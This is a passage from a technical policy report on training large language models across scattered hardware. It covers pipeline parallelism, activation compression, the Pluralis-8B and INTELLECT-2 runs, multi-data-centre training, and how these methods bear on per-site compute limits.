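| Precise copy of the parameters (32-bit) | 4 | 32 GB | 280 GB |
| The optimiser's two running averages (32-bit) | 8 | 64 GB | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Number of 24 GB cards needed | | 6 | 47 |

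Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top consumer card, has 24 GB of memory. Newer recipes save space by storing some of these numbers less precisely. *M+Adam* (2026) lists several that need 8 to 10 bytes per parameter, at which an 8B model still takes 64 to 80 GB. A 24 GB card on its own can therefore train a model of about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and somewhat less in practice because training also needs room for intermediate results.

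One way to train a model too large for a card is to keep most of the data in the computer's ordinary memory and copy each layer to the card when it is needed. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, trained models of up to 120 billion parameters this way on a single H200 data-centre chip. *Horizon-LM* (2026) reports the same size with a similar design. But both systems needed 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a normal home computer has. Each computer training a copy of the model would still have to exchange updates for the whole model over its owner's internet connection.

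### Passing work along a pipeline

The alternative is to give each device only part of the model. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) notes that one layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes about 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Even at the full 16 bytes per parameter, a layer needs about 14 GB and fits on a 24 GB card. Long, who founded Pluralis Research, wants open competitors to the large AI companies and wrote the essay to argue that scattered hardware could produce them.

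Pipeline parallelism divides the layers into consecutive stages and puts each stage on a different device. Training then works like this:

1. The first device runs a small piece of the batch, called a microbatch, through its layers. It sends the results, called activations, to the next device.
2. Each later stage does the same with the activations it receives, and the last stage computes the loss.
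3. The last stage calculates how the loss would change with each activation it received, and sends these gradients back. Every earlier stage uses them to calculate the gradients of its own parameters and the gradients that it must send further back.
4. After enough microbatches, each stage updates its own parameters.

If only one microbatch is in the pipeline, all the stages but one are idle. The remedy is to send many microbatches in close succession. With S equally fast stages, M microbatches and instant transfers, the idle share of the time is

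idle share = (S − 1) / (M + S − 1)

For seven stages, this is 86% with one microbatch, 43% with eight and 16% with 32.

Slow links add more waiting because a pipeline stage has to send and receive data for every microbatch, whereas a DiLoCo replica can train for hundreds of steps before it sends anything.

### Why wide models suit slow links

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) showed that this problem shrinks as models grow. A model's width, d, is the number of values it uses to represent each token. For each token, a stage multiplies d values by matrices with about d² entries, then sends d values to the next stage. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the computation but only doubles the traffic, which halves the bandwidth needed per unit of computation.

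The name "square-cube law" comes from a simplified model in which the batch grows along with the width, so traffic grows with the square of the width and computation with its cube. The ratio of computation to traffic still grows in proportion to the width, as it does when the batch size is fixed.

They measured the effect with V100 chips, one stage per server, over links of 500 megabits per second. The table gives the share of time that the chips spent working:

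| Round-trip delay | BERT-base (width 768) | Width 4,096 | GPT-3 layers (width 12,288) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 32.1% | 82.1% |
| 50 ms | 4.9% | 20.1% | 70.3% |
| 100 ms | 2.8% | 14.9% | 60.2% |
| 200 ms | 1.5% | 10.1% | 48.5% |

A delay of 100 milliseconds is typical between continents, so layers as wide as GPT-3's can keep distant chips fairly busy even without compression.

Faster chips partly cancel this gain because they finish each microbatch sooner and then wait for the network. In another test by Ryabinin and colleagues, a pool of slow T4 chips reached 92% of the speed it would have reached on a perfect network, while a pool of faster A100s reached only 66%. The law also assumes that every token uses all of a layer's parameters. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few, so their memory needs grow faster than the computation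 that could hide network delays.

A simple pipeline is also fragile, since losing one device stops everything. SWARM therefore assigns several devices to each stage and routes each microbatch during training, favouring fast devices and skipping those that don't respond. It also moves devices from underused stages to overloaded ones. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using a 32-hour record of real cloud servers joining and leaving. Rebalancing every five minutes kept the pipeline at 96% of the best possible speed, compared with 83% without rebalancing. By the last hour, the figures were 89% and 45%.

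They then trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 T4 chips in servers that the cloud provider could withdraw at any time. Its loss fell much as it did in an ordinary run on 128 A100s. The model had only a billion parameters but reused them across many layers, so it took as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model. The run therefore needed unusually little memory and bandwidth for the amount of computation involved.

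### Compressing the activations

Pluralis-8B is narrower than GPT-3, with a width of 5,120, and its contributors had chips faster than V100s. One sequence of 4,096 tokens produces 4,096 × 5,120 activations, or 671 megabits at 32 bits each. Sending them at 200 megabits per second takes 3.4 seconds, while a typical contributor needed less than 0.3 seconds to process a microbatch. Without compression, the chips would have been idle more than 90% of the time.

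Compressing activations is riskier than compressing the updates that replicas exchange. When many replicas average their updates, some errors cancel out. In a pipeline, each stage computes with the distorted output of the one before, so errors can build up. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Subspace Networks* that these errors can grow exponentially with depth. Training failed when the team tried to shrink activations 100-fold by sending only the largest entries or by using a standard low-rank approximation.

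Their own method changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum. Ramasinghe and colleagues force all these additions to lie in the same small subspace, meaning that each is a combination of k fixed directions. The sender then needs only k numbers per token to describe the sum, instead of d:

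sent: Z = (X − E) U

rebuilt: X = Z Uᵀ + E

X holds the activations, and U is a d × k matrix whose columns are the k directions. E is the part of the sum that comes from fixed tables for the tokens and their positions, which both devices already have. The rest of X is a combination of the k directions, so the receiver can recover X exactly. The gradients travel back in the same compressed form. Pluralis-8B used a k of about 51, which makes each message 100 times smaller and cuts the 3.4 seconds to 0.03.

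Over links of 80 megabits per second, a model with 2 billion parameters processed 592 tokens per second with the method's compression and 36 without it. Over data-centre links of 100 gigabits per second, it processed 603.

The effect on quality is less clear. No information is lost when data is sent between devices, but a model whose layers can write in only 51 directions may learn less. Ramasinghe and colleagues found no such loss. After 12 billion tokens, their compressed 640-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.53, slightly better than the 12.61 of an ordinary one.

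Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, found a large loss when they tested the same method against uncompressed training on equal numbers of tokens:

| Model size | Compression | Loss, uncompressed | Loss, fixed subspace | Loss, learned subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 4× | 3.13 | 3.39 | 3.16 |
| 500M | 6× | 2.84 | 3.09 | 2.79 |
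| 1B | 8× | 2.68 | 3.05 | 2.72 |

With a fixed subspace, the 1B model did worse than the uncompressed 500M model, which used about a quarter of the compute. The last column shows the team's own method, in which each stage learns its own subspace during training. It loses very little, though nobody has tried it on a model above a billion parameters or at 100-fold compression.

Neither team is neutral, since Ramasinghe and colleagues work for Pluralis and Janson and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Janson and colleagues may not have tuned the original method well, and they used a different optimiser for most of the parameters, although the fixed subspace did even worse with AdamW. How much this compression degrades the model is probably the largest unknown in judging Pluralis-8B.

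### How the Pluralis-8B run worked

Pluralis Research trained the model from 14 May to 23 June 2026, using 3.08×10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1. The system, called Agora, divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, which had six layers each, and contributors could join the five middle stages, which had four each. Judging by the size of the weight exchanges, a middle stage had about 0.9 billion parameters, which would fit on a 24 GB card even at 16 bytes per parameter. The software kept the optimiser state in system memory to leave more room on the card for activations.

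Hundreds of programs called trainers moved the data and needed no graphics card. Each trainer took one sequence at a time, sent it to a worker in the first stage, collected the activations and sent them to a worker in the next stage. Workers kept nothing between the forward and backward passes, so they recalculated what they needed when the gradients came back. This took extra computation but made each worker easy to replace.

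About 15 workers served each middle stage at any time, each with its own copy of the stage's parameters. As in DiLoCo, the copies trained separately and drifted apart between exchanges. Every 20 steps, the workers averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. A worker had usually trained a little further by the time an average arrived, so the software added the difference between the average and the worker's old values to its current values, which preserved the recent progress.

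### Who supplied the hardware

The 330 contributor nodes belonged to 176 operators, and at most 60 took part at once. Each node needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

*Agora* describes the nodes as predominantly consumer GPUs, but only 55% had consumer cards (the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090). Another 23% had professional workstation cards, and 22% had the L40S, a data-centre card. By late June, the share of online nodes with consumer cards had fallen to about 40%. The median node had 504 GB of system memory, which suggests that many contributors used servers or powerful workstations rather than gaming computers.

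A typical home connection might not have been fast enough either. Pluralis calculated that a node might need to send and receive 113 to 186 megabits per second at busy times, two to three times the typical home upload speed of 60.

Pluralis also supplied a lot of the hardware, running 8 nodes in the first stage, 16 in the last and 4 in each middle stage. The nodes in the first and last stages averaged a peak rate of 504 trillion operations per second, the same as an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. If its 20 middle-stage nodes were similar, Pluralis provided about 56% of the run's computing power.

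The whole pool was equivalent to about 40 H100s. No contributor's card was equivalent to more than about half an H100, far below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in Scher's draft treaty. If each node is counted as about half an H100, Pluralis's own 44 nodes add up to about 22 H100-equivalents, so they would exceed the limit if they were all in one data centre.

The run depended on Pluralis in other ways too. Only its nodes calculated the averages, and a central service decided who could join and assigned each newcomer to a stage. The service was also meant to check that newcomers ran unmodified software. Pluralis had nodes in every stage of this run and could have assembled the whole model, although it presents Agora as a system in which no single party holds the full model.

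### Speed and quality

The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of the cards' combined peak capacity. That is 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves when it trains Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison measures only processing speed and leaves out any loss of quality from compression, so it isn't enough to determine how much more hardware a pool would need to produce an equally good model.

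The last stage, which ran on Pluralis's own machines, was the slowest, and its cards were busy 81% of the time. Cards in the middle stages were busy only 42% to 50% of the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare capacity there in case contributors left. Contributors with the shortest network delays processed 98 microbatches a minute, and those with the longest processed 58. Some of that gap came from hardware, since the nodes with short delays more often had L40S cards. Bandwidth above the required minimum made no difference.

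The final training loss was 2.41. Pluralis also trained a reference model on a cluster of identical, reliable machines. The reference had a slightly lower loss at the same number of steps, but it ran for only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same subspace compression and partial averaging, so the comparison is good evidence that unreliable and mismatched hardware did little harm over the first 45% of the run, but it doesn't resolve the dispute over how much the compression degrades training.

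Pluralis had also scheduled the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, over 154,900 steps. It stopped training at step 60,000, before the small updates that usually lower the loss towards the end, so the method may be able to reach a loss below 2.41.

### Coping with mixed and unreliable nodes

Contributor nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. With about 60 online at once, the average stay was roughly three and a half days. New nodes usually started with an outdated copy of their stage. For 400 steps they only received averages, and for another 100 they processed data without influencing the shared parameters. At about 50 seconds per step, these 500 steps took almost seven hours. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

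Pluralis tested how much disruption the system could take in smaller runs with a billion parameters, using identical L40S cards and artificially slowed connections:

- **Unequal speeds.** Some workers processed ten times as much data as others, but the loss stayed close to that of a run with equal workers. When Pluralis added 36 workers with delays of 80 milliseconds, averaging slowed and seven of them dropped out after repeated failures. Progress slowed for a while and then recovered.
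- **Failed averaging.** Training nearly stalled when fewer than about 85% of the workers completed each round of averaging. It picked up again once the faulty workers were gone. In the main run, any worker that failed two rounds out of three shut itself down.
- **Changing workers between passes.** If a different worker handled the backward pass, it calculated gradients from slightly different parameters. After 8,000 steps the loss was about 0.4 higher than when the same worker handled both passes, so Agora sends each microbatch back the way it came.

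Researchers disagree about how mature decentralised pipeline training is. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), also from Pluralis, calls it well established. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that mixed hardware, unstable connections and institutional firewalls remain unsolved problems at the scale that broad participation would require. Its experiments, run across several universities, used models of at most a billion parameters. Pluralis-8B shows that the method works with about a hundred nodes, nearly half of them under one company's control.

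### How far this is from frontier scale

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 3,200 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B, and Grok 4 used about 16,000 times as much. At Pluralis-8B's training speed, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 350 years. Finishing in 100 days would require about 1,300 pools of the same size.

Pluralis kept the run small even though more volunteers wanted to join. Clients at 612 internet addresses asked to take part, and 404 of them never got in, mostly because the run was full. Pluralis limited the numbers partly because more workers per stage means more copies that can drift apart. For the same reason, it didn't add more of its own machines to the last stage, even though that stage was slowing down the rest. The shared directory that nodes use to find one another also became about ten times slower when contributors first joined.

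A larger model would have more stages, so it could use more devices without more copies of each stage. Agora's designers expect the square-cube law to make such a model easier to train over slow links, since each stage would do more computation for every byte it sends. But each microbatch would also cross the internet more times, and nobody has tested a public pipeline with thousands of nodes.

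## Joining several data centres into one training run

Large AI companies also train models on hardware in separate places, but their task is easier than that of Pluralis or Covenant AI. They join a few very large sites, control all of them, and can pay for dedicated fibre-optic cables between them. If the cables are fast enough, the sites can average their gradients after every batch, as chips in one building do. The model then learns as it would in a single data centre, and the distance only makes training slower.

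### Why companies split a run

Electricity is the main reason to spread a training run across several data centres. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would take some work, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025). Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also worry that a giant customer could go bankrupt or need less power than planned, and they can replace a smaller customer more easily. Microsoft built a data centre in Atlanta, far from the first one of the same design in Wisconsin, because of land and power, according to the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

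Splitting a run also lets a company combine chips of different ages. Douillard (2026) of Google DeepMind points out in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that new chips don't reach every site at once. A company that can mix generations therefore has more hardware for each run. Microsoft plans to connect older and newer supercomputers in this way, according to *Infinite scale* (2025).

### Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run

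To test how far multi-site training could scale, Epoch AI designed a training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect them. Together the sites would hold 3.7 million Nvidia chips, which could perform 5×10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. That is a hundred times the compute used for Grok 4. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens.

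Each site would process a share of every batch in proportion to its capacity. Whether the network could keep up with the exchange of gradients depends on four numbers:

1. **Time per batch.** Beyond a certain size, larger batches barely improve each update. Epoch AI estimates that size at 1.1 billion tokens, which means 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds.
2. **Time allowed for the exchange.** To lengthen the run by at most 5%, the sites must finish each exchange in about 250 milliseconds.
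3. **Delay.** Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so 4,800 km takes 24 milliseconds. The switches at all 23 sites add less than one more.
4. **Transmission.** At 16 bits per entry, the gradient comes to 1.15 million gigabits. A link of 6 million gigabits per second carries it in about 190 milliseconds.

Each exchange would therefore take about 220 milliseconds, and together the exchanges would add less than five days to the run, even if the chips were idle during them.

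A link of that speed has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and 100 million times the typical home upload speed. But it would be cheap compared with the rest of the project. Epoch AI puts the fibre at $290 million and the switches at $120 million. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, and the racks of chips another $150 billion.

The batch size is probably the weakest assumption, since Epoch AI extrapolated it from much smaller runs. If batches had to stay at DeepSeek v3's 63 million tokens, each would take 0.27 seconds to process, and exchanges of 0.22 seconds would lengthen the run by about 80%. The company would then have to buy much more bandwidth.

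Epoch AI still expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Long links can fail, and software that schedules work and saves progress across many sites is harder to write. A developer would also need permits from many local authorities, and skilled workers and materials at every site. A single campus is a safer investment because it can run any training method that works across distant sites, as well as future methods that might need too much communication to run across them.

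The design can't simply be scaled down to exempt clusters. Its smallest site has about 110,000 chips, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second port for outside traffic. A cluster of fifteen such chips could send at most 6,000 gigabits per second, a thousandth of what the design requires. At that rate, exchanging the gradient would take more than three minutes after every five-second batch.

### What companies have done so far

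Google has trained models across data centres since at least 2023. For Gemini Ultra, it used pods of 4,096 TPUs, its own AI chips (Gemini Team, 2023, *Gemini*). The chips in each pod divided the model among themselves, and the pods averaged their gradients in the usual way. For Gemini 2.5, Google did the same with larger pods of 8,960 chips. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the chips were computing 93.4% of the time. Google attributes the rest to hardware failures and recovery from them, so the figure is little help in estimating how much the distance between data centres slows training.

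Google has not disclosed how far apart the data centres where it trained Gemini 2.5 were. Epoch AI suspects they were two to four neighbouring buildings, possibly all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. If so, Epoch AI's directory would count them as a single site.

The clearest public measurement over a long distance comes from Nvidia. Its engineers first trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips in Chicago. They then used 1,536 chips in Chicago and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%.

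Nvidia kept the traffic between the cities low by averaging gradients in three stages. The chips at each site first added up their gradients, with each chip responsible for one slice of the total. Each chip then exchanged only its slice with the other city. Finally, the chips at each site shared the finished slices. The long link therefore carried one combined gradient per site instead of one per chip. The software also sent the data in small pieces while the chips were computing.

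A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the two cities and back, twice as long as Epoch AI's formula predicts for 1,000 km. Doubling the delay in the 23-site design would lengthen each exchange to about 240 milliseconds, which is still within the limit.

Other companies have disclosed less. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.5 on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", but Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between the data centres are not public. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre so that these and future sites can work on the same training job. In its two accounts of the project, Microsoft gives no efficiency figure and names no model trained across both sites.

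Under its "East Data, West Computing" plan, China is trying to connect eight hubs and ten large data-centre clusters into one national computing network (Hanso, 2025). In a pilot, China Telecom trained a model with 177 billion parameters on 1,024 chips over 500 km of fibre (Developing Telecoms, *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*).

Liu Yunjie, director of a research network that links 40 Chinese cities, told state media that connected computing centres reach 98% of the efficiency of a single centre, Gizmodo reports. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes the network as test infrastructure. Its best-known demonstration was a transfer of 72 terabytes over about 1,000 km in 1.6 hours, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 100 gigabits per second, at which one gradient of Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model would take almost a minute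 to send. The transfer is evidence of a fast link, but it doesn't support the 98% figure for training.

### Training without waiting for every site

Ordinary synchronisation makes every chip wait for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop the whole run. DiLoCo's replicas also wait for one another at each exchange. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) removed that wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divide the hardware into learners, groups of chips that each hold a replica, and train as follows:

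1. Each learner trains on its own data and never pauses for the others.
2. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the software merges the model in fragments. Here there are 24, and it merges one per step.
3. A central program called the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported their progress. In most of the experiments, one was enough.
4. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits slightly longer so that slower learners can take part. This extra time is the grace window.
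5. The syncer merges the learners' versions of the fragment, applies DiLoCo's outer update and sends back the result. The learners replace their old copies and continue training.

Learners that have done more work since the last merge count for more:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

If a slow learner takes half as many steps as the others, with batches of the same size, it gets half their weight. If it takes the same number of steps with batches half the size, it gets a quarter of their weight.

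Douillard and colleagues tested the method on eight learners with two generations of TPU. The slowest learner was 18% behind the fastest, and the team added further random differences of 10%. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters under three settings. Goodput is the share of the available computing time that goes into useful training steps, and the last two columns are average benchmark scores:

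| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 learners | No | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 learner | No | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 learner | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, a short extra wait, the syncer usually merged only one learner's work at a time, and the model became much worse. Adding the window restored the quality without leaving any chips idle.

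The team also simulated hardware failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average, so a chip failed somewhere in the cluster about every 26 seconds. Training with eight independent learners kept goodput at 88%, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continues on the remaining chips after a failure. Google DeepMind's announcement compares the 88% with 27%, the result for ordinary training that stops and waits for repairs. Google had already used the method that continues after failures for Gemini 2.5, so 58% is the fairer baseline.

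Under these simulated failures, a model with 5 billion parameters scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision, almost the same as the 70.1 and 58.7 of an ordinary run without failures. But adding learners may lower quality somewhat. With 16 learners and no failures, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 33.6 on vision, compared with 38.2 for ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce this loss.

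The Decoupled DiLoCo paper calculates that ordinary training of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight sites would need links of 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo would need 0.84 gigabits per second. The researchers then used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread over four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data centre, while ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large ordinary run would reserve more bandwidth.

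Learners can also join for part of a run. In one test, four learners trained throughout and twelve more joined intermittently. The run finished in 62% of the original time, with the same total compute and similar benchmark scores. A company could therefore use chips that are idle at night, or that another project has released for a few days.

### Why a limit on each site is not enough

A limit on the size of each site would do little to restrict a company that owns several. Suppose a rule allowed at most 100,000 H100-equivalents per site. Ten sites of that size would have about the same capacity as Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, and if the distance between them slowed training by 5%, they could train a model as fast as 950,000 H100-equivalents in one place. A rule that defines a cluster as the machines in a single data centre, as a US executive order did in 2023, would also count the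 ten sites separately.

Counting chips by owner rather than by site would close the loophole of splitting a training run across several data centres. The exemption for small clusters would not cover Epoch AI's design, because even its smallest site has about 275,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 17,000 times the limit in Scher's draft treaty.

Heim and Pilz also argued in Transformer that a company with many small sites would have to connect them with huge amounts of fibre, and that governments could easily track the construction. This is convincing for ordinary synchronisation, which would require about 120 pairs of fibres between neighbouring sites in Epoch AI's design for a 72-trillion-parameter model. With Decoupled DiLoCo and 4-bit updates, the same model would need roughly 2,500 gigabits per second, about a twentieth of what one pair can carry. Nobody has trained a model nearly that large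 this way. But if the method works as well at larger scales, medium-sized sites could act as one large site over existing cables.

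## Reinforcement learning and data generation on scattered hardware

Pretraining is hard to spread across scattered machines because they have to keep exchanging gradients, parameters or activations. Some later stages of training avoid most of that traffic. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes a large share of the computing, and each machine can do it without contacting the others.

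Kryś and colleagues explain the difference by counting passes through the model. In pretraining, every forward pass, which produces predictions, is followed by a backward pass, which produces a gradient. In reinforcement learning, the model makes a forward pass for each token it generates, and one attempt can run to thousands of tokens. There can easily be 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass, so the machines rarely need to synchronise.

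That ratio is a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic, because one backward pass covers every token in an attempt. By the usual estimates, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. But Epoch AI points out that generation can take more chip time than training, because its speed depends on how fast a chip can read the parameters from memory.

### Asynchronous reinforcement learning, step by step

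In the simplest set-up, the same chips take turns generating and training. Asynchronous reinforcement learning gives the two jobs to different machines, which work at the same time:

1. The trainer, usually a single cluster, publishes the model's latest parameters, and the generation nodes download them.
2. Each node writes a group of attempts at a problem, for example 16.
3. A program scores every attempt, by checking the final answer or by running tests on the code. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
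4. The nodes send the text and the scores to the trainer.
5. The trainer calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.
6. Meanwhile, the nodes keep generating with the old parameters until the new ones arrive.

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

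Because of step 6, the pool's trainer learns from text written by a slightly outdated model. Developers accept this even inside one data centre because it saves time. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports that training ran about twice as fast when generating text and training used separate chips as when they shared them. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training a model of 397 billion parameters with 256 H200 chips for each job, allowing a delay of up to four updates.

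### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect tried the method over the internet in 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of training a 32-billion-parameter model. Contributors' machines generated the model's attempts at tasks, and a trusted cluster used them to train it. Epoch AI says the run used over 800 nodes and, in December 2025, called it the largest decentralised reinforcement-learning run to date. The paper's acknowledgements name only 18 contributors, so some of them probably ran many nodes, even if the list is incomplete.

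Each step used 4,096 attempts. At 10,000 tokens per attempt and 4 bytes per token, that is about 160 megabytes of text from all contributors together. In ordinary data parallelism, a single replica would have to send a 128-gigabyte gradient.

The downloads were much larger because every node needed the whole 62-gigabyte model at each step. Each download took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. Meanwhile, nodes kept generating with parameters from two or more steps earlier, so the trainer's chips were rarely idle. At 200 megabits per second, the minimum for Pluralis-8B, the download would take 41 minutes, about twice as long as the trainer needed for a step.

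Generation also needs less memory than training. A node needs only enough to hold the 16-bit working copy of the parameters, about 64 gigabytes for INTELLECT-2, plus some room for the text in progress. Training takes 512 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. Three or four 24 GB cards could therefore generate attempts, while training would need at least 22. Kryś and colleagues note that a single Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. However, the model must be compressed to about 6 bits per parameter to fit, and INTELLECT-2's checks were designed to reject text from models compressed like this.

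The checks were necessary because a contributor could save money by running a smaller model. Each node sent short fingerprints of the model's internal values along with its text. A validator could recalculate them up to 100 times faster than the node had generated the text, because it processed all the tokens at once. The software also chose each node's problems, so nobody could pick the easy ones, and it expelled nodes that failed the checks.

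Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training. If generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, this would mean that the nodes generated at least 12 tokens for each one used in training. Either the run discarded more than 90% of the tokens it generated, or the reported ratio compares the chips' capacity rather than the computation they performed.

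The finished model was barely better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Even these gains are doubtful. Kryś and colleagues write that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than QwQ-32B in the benchmarks in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025). They say the cause could be the decentralised training or wider problems with reinforcement learning. Jaghouar and colleagues explain the small gains differently, saying that QwQ-32B was hard to improve because it had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

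Outdated parameters were probably not the main problem. In an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewards rose just as fast with parameters up to four steps old as with current ones. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that hundreds of scattered nodes can supply a trainer with usable text, but weak evidence that training on that text produces a better model.

### Sending only the parameters that changed

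Since INTELLECT-2, researchers have found a way to shrink the downloads. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of the 16-bit parameters were identical before and after each update.

The reason is rounding. The 16-bit format can register a change only if it is larger than roughly 1/256 of the parameter's value. For a parameter of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. The trainer keeps a 32-bit copy in which small changes add up, but the 16-bit value may not change for dozens of updates. The effect is weaker in pretraining, which uses larger updates.

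The trainer can therefore send only the positions and new values of the parameters that changed, and each node still ends up with an exact copy of the full model. Miahi, who works for Covenant AI, and Belilovsky tested this over the public internet on models with 7 billion parameters. The average download fell from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes, and the models steadily improved at mathematics and programming.

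They calculate that a node with 50 seconds of work between downloads needs 0.2 gigabits per second to stay busy 90% of the time, which a good home connection can provide. Full downloads would require 20 gigabits per second. If INTELLECT-2's downloads were a hundred times smaller, each would take about 8 seconds instead of 14 minutes.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that over 99% of parameters often stay the same, and reports about 100 times less traffic with no loss of accuracy. Another option is LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) uses LoRA to send smaller updates, partly because some training methods need text generated by the current model and tolerate little delay. ECHO-2, another decentralised system from 2026, still sends the full model to every node.

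Splitting the trainer itself is harder. Miahi and Belilovsky combined their method with DiLoCo so that four trainers could work separately for up to eight steps between exchanges. The trainers could not run for hundreds of steps, as is common in pretraining, because the text from the generation nodes would have become too outdated. Accuracy on mathematics problems matched DiLoCo's, and each trainer sent 1.77 gigabytes per exchange instead of 30.5. Keeping the trainers busy 90% of the time would still take a connection speed of about 2.6 gigabits per second, more than 40 times the typical home upload speed.

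### Generating data with a fixed model

Pooling is easier still when the model generating the data doesn't change. A developer can have a strong model solve many problems and then train another model on the solutions. Each node downloads the strong model once and needs no further updates.

Prime Intellect organised such a project, SYNTHETIC-2, in the summer of 2025. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), contributors generated four million worked solutions and other answers, and connected 1,253 chips within three days. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions for other models to learn from. Three smaller models attempted the problems to show how hard they were, since a model learns little from problems that are too easy or too hard.

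Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes software that split DeepSeek-R1 into a pipeline across devices because the model is too large for most nodes. The last device sent each new token back to the first, and no gradients had to pass back through the stages. Checking the output took about a 25th as much work as generating it.

The pool included consumer cards, but 736 of its chips were H100s or H200s in 92 nodes of eight. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak computing speed, so each of these nodes had 8 H100-equivalents, half the limit in Scher's draft treaty. If the nodes were all in separate places, the whole pool would have been exempt.

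### Why INTELLECT-3 went back to one cluster

In July 2025, Prime Intellect announced that its next step would be another distributed reinforcement-learning run. But the company trained its next major model, INTELLECT-3, on 512 H200s in one cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) gives no reason for the change. The model has 106 billion parameters and started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored higher than Z.ai's finished version on every test, for example 90.8% to 84.6% on AIME 2024.

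Most of the hardware did not need to be in the same place. The team used 44 nodes for generation and 16 for training. Each generation node ran as an independent server, and output grew in proportion to the number of nodes. The trainer also accepted attempts generated with old parameters, discarding an attempt only if more than eight versions of the model had contributed to it.

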